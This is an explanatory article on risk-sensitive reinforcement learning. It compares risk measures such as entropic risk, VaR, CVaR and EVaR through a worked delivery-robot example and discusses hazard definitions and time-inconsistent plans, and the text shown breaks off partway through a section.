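# Risk-sensitive reinforcement learning and its dependence on hazards defined in advance

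## What does risk mean for a reinforcement-learning agent?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, a program that chooses actions, learns from experience, usually to get the highest average reward. In risk-sensitive reinforcement learning, the agent also tries to avoid rare, very bad outcomes. Researchers have built such agents in three main ways. The first scores the whole spread of possible results with a risk measure, a function that gives bad results extra weight. The second limits the probability of entering states that the designers have forbidden. The third uses an energy function, which assigns each state a number that is low where the system is safe, and the controller must keep that number low. All three need someone to describe the danger to the algorithm beforehand, and researchers don't yet know how far newer methods can loosen that requirement.

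### States, actions and returns

The standard model of a task is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. For a delivery robot, a state might record the robot's position, its battery charge and whether it is carrying a parcel, and an action might be to drive forward or to turn. After each action, the robot enters a new state and receives a numerical reward. The probabilities of the possible next states depend only on the current state and the action, not on how the robot reached that state. This is called the Markov property. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state.

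The return is the sum of the rewards that the agent collects over one run, usually with later rewards counted for less. Geibel and Wysotzki (2005), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, write it as

$$R=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}r_{t}$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 10 that arrives ten steps from now adds only about 3.5 to the return. Discounting shrinks distant disasters in the same way. A penalty of 50 that lies twenty steps ahead counts as roughly 6.

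Because the transitions are random, the same policy can start twice from the same state and earn two different returns. $R$ is therefore a random variable with a distribution, and the value of a state under a policy is the mean of that distribution. Ordinary algorithms such as Q-learning, which estimates from experience the expected return of each action in each state, look for the policy with the highest value. (Usage varies: García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give the name "return" to the expected sum itself, which hides the distinction that matters most for risk.)

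### Where the average leads

Suppose the robot has two routes to its customer. The short one returns +10 with probability 0.95 and −50, a crash, with probability 0.05. The long one always returns 6. The short route averages

$$0.95\times 10+0.05\times(-50)=7$$

so an agent that maximises the average takes it, every time.

For some owners the short route is the right choice. Over a thousand deliveries it earns about 7,000, against 6,000 for the other route, so if a crash means a new bumper that costs fifty units, the owner comes out ahead even after about fifty crashes. In *Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, Shen, Tobia and colleagues (2014) describe the risk-neutral rule, which picks the option with the highest expected reward, as economically rational. They say the same of risk aversion, the preference for a more certain but possibly lower reward, as when an investor picks a bank account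 with a low guaranteed rate over a stock that might do much better or lose heavily.

The average is a poor guide when losses do not simply add up. If a crash destroys the robot, its owner has a better than even chance of losing it within fourteen deliveries, and the average over a thousand is of little use. The average also fixes how much gain offsets a crash. With these rewards, the short route has the higher average, and the agent accepts its crashes, until the probability of a crash exceeds one in fifteen or, at the original probability, until the penalty exceeds 70.

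Heger (1994), in *Consideration of Risk in Reinforcement Learning*, warned that the expected value can be "treacherous" as a criterion. His example, which García and Fernández reproduce, has three states and two policies. One policy has an average return of $311+2\gamma$ but can return as little as $44+2\gamma$, while the other averages $310+2\gamma$ and never returns less. An agent that maximizes only the mean would choose the first policy, whose average is one unit higher but whose worst case is 266 units lower.

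*Finite-Time Analysis of Discounted Exponential-Utility Reinforcement Learning* (Naskar, Vivek and colleagues, 2026) reports the same preference in agents that have to learn their route. The experiment used a grid of 4 by 12 cells with a cliff along the bottom edge between start and goal. Each step carries a penalty of 1 and a fall carries a penalty of 30. A move can go astray with probability 0.02 in the row beside the cliff and 0.8 in the middle row, but the top row is not slippery. The top row is therefore safe but slow to reach. Across ten training runs of 500 episodes each, ordinary Q-learning favoured the short path beside the cliff. Two algorithms with adjustable risk aversion moved to routes farther from the edge when risk aversion was set high, and one of them behaved much like Q-learning when it was set near zero. The grid is tiny, but every agent faced the same environment, so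 the change of route came from the change of objective.

### Variability and danger

Wang and Chapman (2021) begin *Risk-averse autonomous systems* with definitions of risk from outside the field. Dictionaries define it as "possibility of loss or injury" and also as a thing that creates or suggests a hazard, while the International Organization for Standardization defines it as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". The reinforcement-learning literature has inherited this ambiguity and uses "risk" for two quantities. Much confusion comes from switching between them.

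Most researchers in the field use "risk" to mean some feature of the distribution of returns, either how widely they vary or how bad the bad ones are. As Wang and Chapman point out, the risk-neutral approach uses only the mean of that distribution. In the delivery example, returns have a standard deviation of about 13 on the short route and zero on the long one. An agent averse to this kind of risk gives up some average return for a narrower spread or a better worst case.

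Geibel and Wysotzki instead define risk as the probability that the agent ever enters an error state, which is a state the designers have marked as one it must not enter. If the crash is the error state, the short route has a risk of 0.05 and the long one a risk of zero, regardless of the size of the penalty.

Variance and the probability of entering an error state agree in the crash example because the crash is both the error state and the cause of the spread, but they can differ. If a third route took the robot off a loading dock on every trip, with a return of −50 each time, the variance would be zero even though the robot was certain to enter an error state. On a quiet road where traffic lights made the return 0 or 12 with equal chance, the return would vary a good deal without any danger. Geibel and Wysotzki found the first case in a simple grid world, where a policy that headed for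 the error states as fast as possible had no higher variance than one that headed for the goal as fast as possible. Every policy in that grid also had the same worst outcome, so a worst-case criterion could not distinguish them either.

The loading dock is an extreme example, since any criterion that also accounts for the mean would reject a certain −50, but this holds only if the reward penalizes the danger. Suppose instead that a "crash" means the robot clips a pedestrian and still delivers the parcel, and that the reward counts only parcels. The short route then returns 10 on every run. Because the injury doesn't affect the distribution of returns, no function of that distribution, however cautious, can favor the long route.

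It is also not always obvious that the reward should include the danger. Geibel and Wysotzki give the example of a chemical plant that explodes if temperature or pressure passes some threshold. The return corresponds to the plant's yield, and they think it inappropriate for the same number to account for an explosion when human lives are at stake. Error states keep the danger separate from the reward, but designers can only mark them using information the state contains. If the robot's state does not record where the pedestrians are, designers cannot mark the states in which it is too close to one.

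### Randomness and ignorance

So far the robot's prospects have been known exactly, which is rare for real agents. An agent's uncertainty has two sources. *Aleatoric* uncertainty is the variability of the event itself. *Epistemic* uncertainty is the agent's lack of knowledge about the event, and, as *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) explains, it shrinks as the agent gathers more data from the MDP. *Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Regret Bounds* (2018) illustrates the difference with a coin of unknown bias. More flips improve the estimate of the probability of heads but don't make the next flip any less random.

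The robot's 5 per cent chance of a crash is aleatoric, so it would still crash on about one trip in twenty even if it knew the figure exactly. If it has to estimate the figure, a small sample can mislead it. After twenty trips on the short route, a little more than a third of such robots will have seen no crash, and they will estimate an average return of 10 with zero spread. A risk-averse objective that uses only the returns they have seen does not help them.

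Most work on risk-sensitive decisions has dealt with randomness in the environment. *Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2019) argues that this emphasis is wrong for applications such as autonomous driving, because those systems are nearly deterministic and most of the uncertainty comes from missing information. An agent can face both kinds of uncertainty, but more data reduces only the kind that comes from missing information. When the missing information concerns a disaster, collecting that data may be harmful. García and Fernández note that an agent which explores at random must visit an undesirable state before it can label the state undesirable. They conclude that in high-risk environments an agent cannot avoid such states completely without some knowledge from a source other than its own interaction with the system.

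### From Howard and Matheson to the 2015 survey

The study of risk in MDPs is older than most of reinforcement learning. Howard and Matheson (1972), in *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes*, replaced the average with a certain equivalent, the sure amount that a decision-maker with a given aversion to risk would accept in place of the gamble. They used an exponential utility function and assumed that the transition probabilities were known. Control theorists soon took up the idea. Chapman and Smith (2021), in *Classical Risk-Averse Control for a Finite-Horizon Borel Model*, trace it through Jacobson's 1973 work on linear systems with Gaussian noise and Whittle's extensions in the 1980s and 1990s. Heger brought risk to learning agents in 1994 with a variant of Q-learning that searches for the policy with the best worst case. Mihatsch and Neuneier (2002), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement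 Learning*, found the worst-case criterion typically too restrictive. Gaskett tested Heger's algorithm on a random cliff world in 2003 and found it so pessimistic that he judged it could do more harm than good. Geibel proposed error states in 2001, and his 2005 paper with Wysotzki applied them to the control of a feed tank.

In 2015, García and Fernández sorted safe reinforcement learning methods into two groups, and their scheme is still useful. The first group changes what the agent optimises, and the second changes how it explores. The first includes worst-case criteria, risk-sensitive criteria with an adjustable parameter, constraints on the policy, and other criteria borrowed largely from finance. Geibel and Wysotzki's method is one of the risk-sensitive criteria because it weighs return against the probability of an error state. The second group keeps the objective unchanged and protects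 the agent while it learns, using either outside knowledge (a good starting policy, demonstrations, a teacher who can advise) or a measure of risk that guides exploration. The groups overlap, as García and Fernández admit, because an agent with a new objective will also explore differently. The scheme has no separate category for energy functions.

A cautious objective describes the policy that the agent should end up with. A helicopter learning to hover under such an objective can still crash many times before it reaches that policy if it picks some of its actions at random.

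### Losses, hazards and hazard definitions

Safety engineers use more exact terms for what the agent should avoid. In the *STPA Handbook*, a guide to a widely used method of safety analysis, Leveson and Thomas (2018) distinguish losses from hazards. A loss involves something stakeholders value, such as a life, a vehicle, a mission, or a reputation. A hazard is a system state or set of conditions that will lead to a loss in some worst-case environment.

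Under the worst-case clause, a chemical plant that releases toxic gas is in a hazardous state even if the wind carries the gas away from the town and nobody is harmed. The analysis treats the release as the hazard because the designers can control it, whereas they cannot control the wind. A hazard must also be a condition that the system can avoid while still serving its purpose. "Aircraft in flight" could lead to a loss in a bad enough environment, but it is not a hazard because aircraft are built to fly.

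By this standard, the robot's crash is a loss. The hazard comes earlier, when the robot moves too close to an obstacle, and it may not lead to a crash. Papers on reinforcement learning often don't distinguish hazards from losses. García and Fernández give helicopter crashes and company bankruptcies as examples of error states, but both are losses. An agent that learns only from crashes gets no signal from near misses, which are far more common in most systems and do much less harm.

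Designers must translate a requirement such as "the robot must keep a safe distance from obstacles" into a formal object that a learning algorithm can use, called the *hazard definition*. Its form depends on the method. An agent that optimises a risk measure of the return usually receives the hazard as a penalty in the reward, like the −50 for a crash. Methods that limit the probability of danger use either a set of error states or a cost signal, a second stream of numbers beside the reward that records each violation of a safety constraint. For an energy function, the designers write a formula over the states and set a level that its value must not exceed. For example, the value might rise as the robot nears an obstacle, and rise faster when the robot is moving quickly.

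## Which risk measures can replace the average, and how do they differ?

A risk measure turns the distribution of returns into one number, and a risk-averse agent looks for the policy with the highest such number instead of the highest average. The delivery robot's short route returns +10 on 19 trips in 20 and −50 on the other, for an average of 7, while its long route always returns 6. A guaranteed return of 6 scores 6 under all the usual measures, so the agent takes the long route whenever the short one scores less than 6.

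The risk measures here apply to returns, so a higher score is better. Much of the literature comes from finance and uses losses instead, which flips the signs and makes the worst case a maximum. Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues point out in *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) that the two conventions rank policies identically.

### Utility and entropic risk

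Economists model caution with a utility function $u$, which converts money or reward into satisfaction. An agent that maximises expected utility ranks policies by $\mathbb{E}[u(R)]$. If $u$ is concave, each extra unit of return adds less satisfaction than the one before, and a loss outweighs a gain of the same size. The certainty equivalent, the sure return with the same expected utility, puts the result back into units of return:

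$$C_u(R)=u^{-1}\big(\mathbb{E}[u(R)]\big)$$

Suppose an owner has 100 in the bank and a utility equal to the logarithm of wealth. The short route leaves this owner with either 110 or 50, a gamble equivalent to a certain 105.75. The route is therefore worth 5.75 to this owner, who prefers the long one. An owner with 200 in the bank values the short route at 6.50 and prefers it. Expected utility uses the whole distribution of returns, but the preferred route also depends on the owner's existing wealth, which a learning agent rarely has information about.

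Exponential utility, $u(x)=-e^{-\beta x}$, removes the dependence on wealth. Its certainty equivalent is the entropic risk measure:

$$\mathrm{ERM}_\beta(R)=-\frac{1}{\beta}\ln \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-\beta R}\big]$$

The parameter $\beta>0$ sets the degree of risk aversion. As $\beta$ approaches zero the score approaches the average, and as $\beta$ grows it approaches the worst possible return. Every outcome affects the score, but an outcome's weight rises exponentially as its return gets worse. At $\beta=0.1$ a crash has a weight of $e^{5}$, about 148, and a normal delivery has a weight of 0.37. The short route scores 6.53 at $\beta=0.005$, 5.97 at $\beta=0.01$ and −20.5 at $\beta=0.1$. The agent switches to the long route once $\beta$ exceeds about 0.0098.

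For small $\beta$ the entropic score is close to the average minus a multiple of the variance. To see this, expand the exponential:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[e^{-\beta R}\big]=1-\beta\,\mathbb{E}[R]+\frac{\beta^2}{2}\mathbb{E}[R^2]-\dots$$

Then apply $\ln(1+x)=x-x^2/2+\dots$ and keep the terms up to $\beta^2$:

$$\ln\mathbb{E}\big[e^{-\beta R}\big]=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}[R]+\frac{\beta^2}{2}\Big(\mathbb{E}[R^2]-\mathbb{E}[R]^2\Big)+\dots$$

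The bracket is the variance. Dividing by $-\beta$ gives

$$\mathrm{ERM}_\beta(R)\approx \mathbb{E}[R]-\frac{\beta}{2}\mathrm{Var}(R)$$

Delétang, Grau-Moya and colleagues show in *Model-Free Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) that the formula is exact if returns follow a normal distribution. (They write risk aversion as a negative $\beta$, so their formula has a plus sign.) For other distributions, the formula omits terms containing the higher moments of the return, which matter when disasters are rare and large. The short route has a variance of $60^2\times0.05\times0.95=171$. At $\beta=0.005$, the approximation gives 6.57, close to the true 6.53. At $\beta=0.01$, it gives 6.15 instead of 5.97, an error large enough to change which route the robot chooses. At $\beta=0.1$, it gives −1.55 instead of −20.5.

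Some researchers use the average minus a multiple of the variance as a risk measure in its own right. This measure penalizes returns above the average as much as returns equally far below it. For example, a third route that returns 4 with probability 0.95 and 64 with probability 0.05 has the same average as the short route, 7, and the same variance, 171. The two routes therefore tie whatever the multiple, even though the third never returns less than 4. Entropic risk at $\beta=0.1$ separates them, giving the third route 4.5 and the short route −20.5.

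Entropic risk is also called "free energy", both by Delétang and colleagues and in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Exponential Criteria* (2022). The term comes from statistical physics, where a difference in free energy is the part of a system's energy that remains available for work after subtracting heat. *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs* (2012) treats that quantity as the certainty equivalent of an uncertain gain. This free energy summarises a distribution of returns and is unrelated to the energy functions of safe control, which score single states.

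### Worst cases, quantiles and tails

The worst-case measure is the lowest return that has any chance of occurring, which is −50 for the short route. The score would still be −50 if the robot crashed only once in a million trips. In *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, Majumdar and Pavone (2017) remark that a car whose goal is never to crash would never leave the garage.

Value at risk (VaR) is a quantile. For a tail fraction $\alpha$, it is the lowest return $x$ such that the agent does no better than $x$ with probability at least $\alpha$:

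$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(R)=\inf\{x:\ P(R\le x)\ge\alpha\}$$

The short route has a 10 per cent VaR of +10. Crashes make up only the worst 5 per cent of trips, so the tenth percentile is an ordinary delivery. The VaR would still be +10 if a crash meant a loss of five million. At a tail fraction of 5 per cent or less, it drops straight to −50. Majumdar and Pavone connect VaR with chance constraints, which cap the probability of a loss above some threshold. They consider these constraints suitable for yes-or-no events such as collisions, but not where the size of the loss matters.

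Conditional value at risk (CVaR) fills that gap by averaging over the whole tail:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R)=\frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^\alpha \mathrm{VaR}_p(R)\,dp$$

In the worst 10 per cent of short trips, half are crashes and half are normal deliveries, so the CVaR is $(−50+10)/2=−20$. CVaR depends on how bad the tail is, but not on returns above it. Some authors use $\alpha$ for the tail fraction and others for the confidence level, so "CVaR at 0.9" and "CVaR at 0.1" can be the same number. A more serious source of error is a common shortcut that averages all returns no higher than the VaR. Acerbi (2001), in *Risk Aversion and Coherent Risk Measures*, warned that this shortcut matches the tail average only under conditions such as a continuous distribution. (He called the shortcut CVaR and the true tail average "expected shortfall", while most later authors treat the names as synonyms.)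 On the short route, no return exceeds the 10 per cent VaR of +10, so the shortcut includes every trip and gives the plain average, 7, instead of −20.

Entropic value at risk (EVaR) combines a tail fraction with exponential weighting. *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures* (2025) derives it from the Chernoff bound, which holds for every $\beta>0$:

$$P(R\le \ell)\ \le\ e^{\beta \ell}\,\mathbb{E}\big[e^{-\beta R}\big]$$

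Setting the right-hand side equal to $\alpha$ and solving for $\ell$ gives a level that the return fails to exceed with probability at most $\alpha$. Each $\beta$ gives a different level, and EVaR is the highest of them:

$$\mathrm{EVaR}_\alpha(R)=\sup_{\beta>0}\Big\{\mathrm{ERM}_\beta(R)+\frac{\ln\alpha}{\beta}\Big\}$$

The user chooses only the tail fraction, and the optimisation finds $\beta$. For the short route with a tail fraction of 10 per cent, the best $\beta$ is about 0.083 and the EVaR score is −43.1. At the same tail fraction, EVaR never exceeds CVaR, and CVaR never exceeds VaR.

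According to *Entropic Risk-Averse Generalized Momentum Methods* (2022), CVaR has the disadvantage that, unlike EVaR, it is not strongly monotone. Suppose half of the robot's customers start to tip, so that half of its normal deliveries return 12 instead of 10. The 10 per cent CVaR stays at −20 because the improvement lies outside the tail, while the EVaR rises by about 0.1. An agent that optimises CVaR is therefore indifferent among policies that differ only in outcomes outside the tail, even though an owner may well care about those outcomes.

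### Two general classes

Several of these measures are special cases of a weighted average over quantiles. Acerbi calls them spectral measures:

$$M_\phi(R)=\int_0^1 \phi(p)\,\mathrm{VaR}_p(R)\,dp$$

The function $\phi$ gives each quantile its weight. A constant $\phi=1$ produces the ordinary average. CVaR has weight $1/\alpha$ up to the tail fraction $\alpha$ and zero beyond it. A smoother choice is $\phi(p)=2(1-p)$, which declines steadily from the worst outcome to the best. It puts a weight of 0.0975 on the crash, which gives the short route a score of 4.15. VaR puts all its weight on a single quantile, so worse outcomes have no weight. Entropic risk doesn't belong to this class, because its weights depend on the size of the returns as well as their rank.

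Optimized certainty equivalents form another class, built from a utility function:

$$\mathrm{OCE}_u(R)=\sup_{\lambda}\big\{\lambda+\mathbb{E}[u(R-\lambda)]\big\}$$

The formula can be read as a person taking a sure amount $\lambda$ now and valuing the rest of the gamble with $u$, with $\lambda$ chosen to maximize the total. *Regret Bounds for Markov Decision Processes with Recursive Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2023) lists the utilities that give familiar measures. A linear $u(t)=t$ gives the average, and $u(t)=(1-e^{-\beta t})/\beta$ gives entropic risk. For CVaR, $u$ is zero for gains and $t/\alpha$ for losses. With $\alpha=0.1$, the best $\lambda$ for the short route is 10, and the formula gives $10-10\times0.05\times60=-20$, as before.

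The average minus $c$ times the variance comes from the utility $u(t)=t-ct^2$. This formula would make utility fall as $t$ rises past $1/(2c)$, so $u$ is kept flat beyond that point. The utility gives the same measure with or without the cut-off as long as no return lies more than $1/(2c)$ above the average.

EVaR is outside this class. *Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning Based on Convex Scoring Functions* (Han, Liu and Yu, 2025) defines a broader class that includes EVaR, variance, and averages with various risk penalties.

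### How people weigh risk

Cumulative prospect theory (CPT) is a description of how people choose, due to the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. Prashanth, Jie and colleagues (2015), in *Cumulative Prospect Theory Meets Reinforcement Learning*, brought it to learning agents. Their running example is traffic control, where the aim is to satisfy travellers, so the travellers' own attitudes to delay are what the agent should model. The value of a random return is

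$$\mathbb{C}(R)=\int_0^\infty w^+\big(P(u^+(R)>z)\big)\,dz-\int_0^\infty w^-\big(P(u^-(R)>z)\big)\,dz$$

Gains and losses have separate utilities, $u^+$ and $u^-$, and separate weighting functions, $w^+$ and $w^-$. The weighting functions inflate small probabilities and deflate large ones. Tversky and Kahneman recommended

$$w(p)=\frac{p^\eta}{\big(p^\eta+(1-p)^\eta\big)^{1/\eta}}$$

with $\eta$ between 0 and 1. As an illustration, take $\eta=0.7$ for gains and losses alike and leave the utilities linear. The 5 per cent chance of a crash then counts as 10.9 per cent, the 95 per cent chance of a delivery counts as 85.6 per cent, and the short route scores 3.1.

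CPT inflates rare gains as well as rare losses, so it can also make an agent take risks. If every sign is reversed, the choice is between a certain −6 and a gamble that returns −10 with probability 0.95 and +50 with probability 0.05. The gamble averages −7, but CPT scores it at −3.1, so the agent takes it. Prashanth and colleagues describe this pattern in people, who prefer a sure gain of \$500 to an even chance of \$1,000 but prefer an even chance of losing \$1,000 to a sure loss of \$500. This may be the right model for an agent that serves commuters, but it is strange for an agent that should avoid disasters, because it makes the agent gamble when things are already going badly.

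### The coherence axioms

With so many candidates, it helps to have a test for them. Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four properties for financial risk and called a measure that has all of them coherent. In terms of returns $X$ and $Y$ and a score $\rho$, they are:

- Monotonicity: if $X\ge Y$ in every outcome, then $\rho(X)\ge\rho(Y)$.
- Translation invariance: $\rho(X+c)=\rho(X)+c$ for any constant $c$.
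- Positive homogeneity: $\rho(kX)=k\rho(X)$ for any $k\ge0$.
- Superadditivity: $\rho(X+Y)\ge\rho(X)+\rho(Y)$. (For losses the inequality reverses, and the property is subadditivity.)

Majumdar and Pavone argue that robots should meet the same standard. They imagine a Robot Certification Agency that requires each owner to deposit enough money to cover what the robot might cost. A robot that costs more than another under all conditions should need at least as large a deposit. Adding a fixed fee to a robot's costs should raise its deposit by exactly that amount, and changing the currency should only convert the deposit. Two robots together should need no more than the sum of their deposits, because one may do well when the other fails.

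| Measure | Setting | Short route | Route chosen | Axioms it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | none | 7 | short | none |
| Expected utility | logarithm, wealth 100 | 5.75 | long | translation, homogeneity, superadditivity |
| Entropic risk | β = 0.005 | 6.53 | short | homogeneity, superadditivity |
| Entropic risk | β = 0.01 | 5.97 | long | homogeneity, superadditivity |
| Entropic risk | β = 0.1 | −20.5 | long | homogeneity, superadditivity |
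| Average minus (β/2) × variance | β = 0.01 | 6.15 | short | monotonicity, homogeneity, superadditivity |
| Worst case | none | −50 | long | none |
| VaR | worst 10% | 10 | short | superadditivity |
| CVaR | worst 10% | −20 | long | none |
| EVaR | worst 10% | −43.1 | long | none |
| Spectral | φ(p) = 2(1−p) | 4.15 | long | none |
| CPT | η = 0.7, linear utility | 3.1 | long | translation, superadditivity |

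The long route scores 6 in every row. With curved utilities, CPT generally fails homogeneity as well.

A failure of monotonicity is hard to excuse. Majumdar and Pavone compare two controllers across four equally likely disturbances. The first costs 1, 2, 3 or 4, and the second costs 2, 2, 3 or 4, so the first is never worse and sometimes better. The average plus the variance is 3.75 for the first and about 3.44 for the second, and a robot that minimises this quantity picks the second. Its costs are higher but less spread out. (Their table also denies this measure translation invariance, which is a slip. A constant shifts the average and leaves the variance alone, and *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* correctly grants it that one axiom.)

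VaR can understate the risk of a group when each member is assessed separately. If three robots take the short route independently, each has a 10 per cent VaR of +10, which suggests 30 for the fleet. But the chance that at least one of them crashes is about 14 per cent, so the fleet's VaR is −30. An owner who checks each robot separately could therefore approve a fleet that fails the same check as a whole. CVaR avoids this problem because a fleet's CVaR is never worse than the sum of its robots' separate scores. In this example, the fleet scores −34.4 and the separate scores add up to −60.

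Entropic risk fails homogeneity because $\beta$ has units. At $\beta=0.01$ the robot takes the long route, which scores 6 against 5.97 for the short one. If its programmers halve every reward, perhaps because they changed currency, and leave $\beta$ alone, the short route scores 3.27 against 3 and the robot switches. Rescaling $\beta$ to match would fix this. But homogeneity may not always be desirable. If an owner can survive a loss of 50 but not a loss of 100, doubling the stakes more than doubles the danger, which is a reason to use a measure that can reflect this. Superadditivity also has a limit, which Majumdar and Pavone acknowledge. A humanoid robot might have one cost for leaning and another for looking away from its target. It can't perform these tasks separately, so it is unclear what diversifying between them would mean.

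### The worst average over altered probabilities

Every coherent measure has a second description. Majumdar and Pavone state the theorem for a finite set of outcomes: there is a closed convex set $\mathcal{Q}$ of probability distributions such that

$$\rho(R)=\min_{Q\in\mathcal{Q}}\mathbb{E}_Q[R]$$

A coherent risk measure is an ordinary average taken under the least favourable probabilities in a set. Coherent measures differ in how far the probabilities in that set may depart from the original ones.

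*Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2024) shows that under CVaR, no outcome may become more than $1/\alpha$ times as likely as before. At a tail fraction of 10 per cent, the 5 per cent chance of a crash can grow tenfold, to 50 per cent. The average is then $0.5\times(-50)+0.5\times10=-20$, the same score as before. EVaR instead limits how much the new distribution can differ from the old one, with a relative entropy of at most $-\ln\alpha$. At the same tail fraction, the crash probability can rise to about 88.5 per cent, which gives an average of −43.1. The worst-case measure lets it rise to 100 per cent.

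Entropic risk isn't coherent, but it has a similar form:

$$\mathrm{ERM}_\beta(R)=\min_Q\Big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[R]+\frac{1}{\beta}\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)\Big\}$$

Here KL is the relative entropy between $Q$ and the original distribution $P$. The formula penalizes changes to the probabilities instead of setting a hard limit on them, and the penalty falls as $\beta$ grows. At $\beta=0.01$, the sum of the average and the penalty is smallest at a crash probability of 8.75 per cent, where the average is 4.75, the penalty is 1.22, and the sum is 5.97. Delétang and colleagues therefore interpret the size of $\beta$ as a degree of distrust in the model.

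Risk aversion also gives an agent some robustness to errors in its model. Suppose the robot believes that it crashes on 5 per cent of trips, but the true figure is 30 per cent. The short route then averages −8, which is still above its 10 per cent CVaR score of −20. That score is a lower bound on the average return for any crash probability up to 50 per cent.

An owner can also apply a risk measure directly to uncertainty about the model, as Benyamine and colleagues do. They treat the transition probabilities as random, average the return over runs for each possible model, and apply the measure to those averages. A single crash then matters less than being wrong about how often crashes happen. If the crash rate is equally likely to be 1 or 9 per cent, the short route averages 9.4 or 4.6 respectively. The CVaR over the worse half of these models is 4.6, so the robot takes the long route.

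Neither CVaR nor EVaR accounts for a crash to which the model gives zero probability. CVaR can multiply the crash's probability by at most ten, and ten times zero is still zero. So neither measure helps a robot that estimates the odds of a crash from its own trips and hasn't seen one yet. In *Robust Risk Under Evolving Uncertainty*, Ganguly and Křetínský (2026) demonstrate this with a disaster to which the model assigns zero probability. When they raise the penalty for the disaster from 50 to 1,000, EVaR doesn't change.

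Their alternative uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures the distance between distributions by how far probability has to move between outcomes. Moving probability to a disaster that had none is then possible but uses part of a limited budget, and in the same test their measure changes by 807.5. For the robot with no recorded crashes, if the distance between a delivery and a crash is 1, a total budget of 0.1 lets 10 per cent of the probability move to the crash, and the short route scores 4. The method can therefore account for a disaster that has zero probability in the model, but only if the model includes it as an outcome and assigns it a penalty.

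### Who sets the degree of caution?

The mathematics does not determine the value of $\beta$ or $\alpha$. For spectral measures, Acerbi says that purely financial arguments provide no natural choice of $\phi$ and that every admissible $\phi$ represents a legitimate attitude to risk.

One way to choose is to ask the owner for the smallest sure reward they would accept in place of the short route. If the answer is 6, $\beta$ is about 0.0098, and the robot can use that value for other decisions with the same units of reward. Majumdar and Pavone suggest learning a measure from how people judge risk in the application at hand. They also expect that regulators may one day prescribe one, as happened in banking, where the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision moved from VaR to CVaR in 2014. One reason to prefer a regulator when a robot shares the pavement with strangers is that an owner who sets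 $\beta$ by their own bank balance accounts for damage to the robot but not for injuries to other people.

Researchers often find $\beta$ by trial. Delétang and colleagues give a rule for normally distributed returns: to get a score $n$ standard deviations below the average, set $\beta$ to $2n$ divided by the standard deviation. They note that the agent doesn't know the scale of its returns in advance, so a good value has to come from experiment. The rule can also be far off when returns aren't normally distributed. For the short route with $n=1$, it gives $\beta\approx0.153$ and predicts a score of about −6, but the true score is −30.4.

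Ganguly and Křetínský make the agent's caution depend on how uncertain it is about its environment. The agent keeps a belief about which of several environments it is in, and the set of altered probabilities shrinks as that belief becomes more certain. In their example, an agent can sprint across a bridge, which earns 100 in a benign environment and loses 1,000 in a hostile one, or crawl across safely but lose some reward. It crawls until it is about 98.3 per cent sure that the environment is benign. They report that this threshold doesn't depend on the parameter that controls the agent's caution. However, their formulas give the same threshold when the parameter is zero, so a risk-neutral agent with the same beliefs would start sprinting at the same moment, which makes the result less reassuring.

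Finding the tail fraction at which the decision changes is often more useful than defending one exact setting. For any tail fraction of at least 5 per cent, the short route has a CVaR of $10-3/\alpha$, which is below 6 for every $\alpha$ under 75 per cent. Owners who disagree about whether to use 5 or 20 per cent therefore agree about the route. A designer can also use the risk measure as a constraint rather than as the objective, and Prashanth and Fu cover both arrangements in their monograph on risk-sensitive reinforcement learning. If the owner wants the highest average with a 10 per cent CVaR of at least −30, the robot takes the short route, because its CVaR of −20 meets the constraint. The owner must then justify the minimum CVaR as well as the tail fraction.

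All of these settings act on the rewards the designers chose. If the designers had recorded a crash as −5 instead of −50, the short route would score 9.19 under entropic risk at $\beta=0.01$, and the robot would take it. But the short route's 10 per cent CVaR would be 2.5, so a robot using that measure would still take the long route. The measures in the table are also law-invariant, meaning that two policies with the same distribution of returns get the same score, whatever events produced those returns. So if the reward counts only parcels, no value of $\beta$ or $\alpha$ can make these measures account for harm to a pedestrian.

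## How does an agent learn a risk-averse policy, and how well does it work?

Once a designer has chosen a risk measure, the agent still has to find a policy that scores well on it. When the measure is the average, dynamic programming does this efficiently by working backwards from the end of the task. The average return from a state is the immediate reward plus the average of what follows, so the best value of each state satisfies the Bellman equation:

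$$V(s)=\max_a\Big\{r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s')\Big\}$$

Here $P(s'\mid s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ leads from state $s$ to state $s'$. An agent that knows $V$ for every next state can choose its action without considering how it reached its current state. Q-learning estimates the same values from experience, one transition at a time.

Marthe (2026), in *Risk-Sensitive Planning in Markov Decision Processes*, attributes this efficiency to the linearity of the average. Most risk measures are not linear, so the best action in a state can depend on what the agent has already earned, or even on outcomes that could have happened but didn't.

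### A plan the robot abandons

Suppose the delivery robot has a 50% chance each morning of getting a contract that pays 100 and requires no delivery. On the other mornings it makes an ordinary delivery, taking either the short route (+10, or −50 with probability 0.05) or the long one (always +6). The owner scores policies by their CVaR over the worst half of days.

When the robot plans the night before, the worst half of days are exactly the delivery days. Those days average 7 by the short route and 6 by the long one, so the best plan is the short route. In the morning there is no contract, and the robot applies the same measure to the delivery ahead. The worst half of short trips averages 4, because one in ten of them ends in a crash. The long route still gives 6, so the robot now prefers it.

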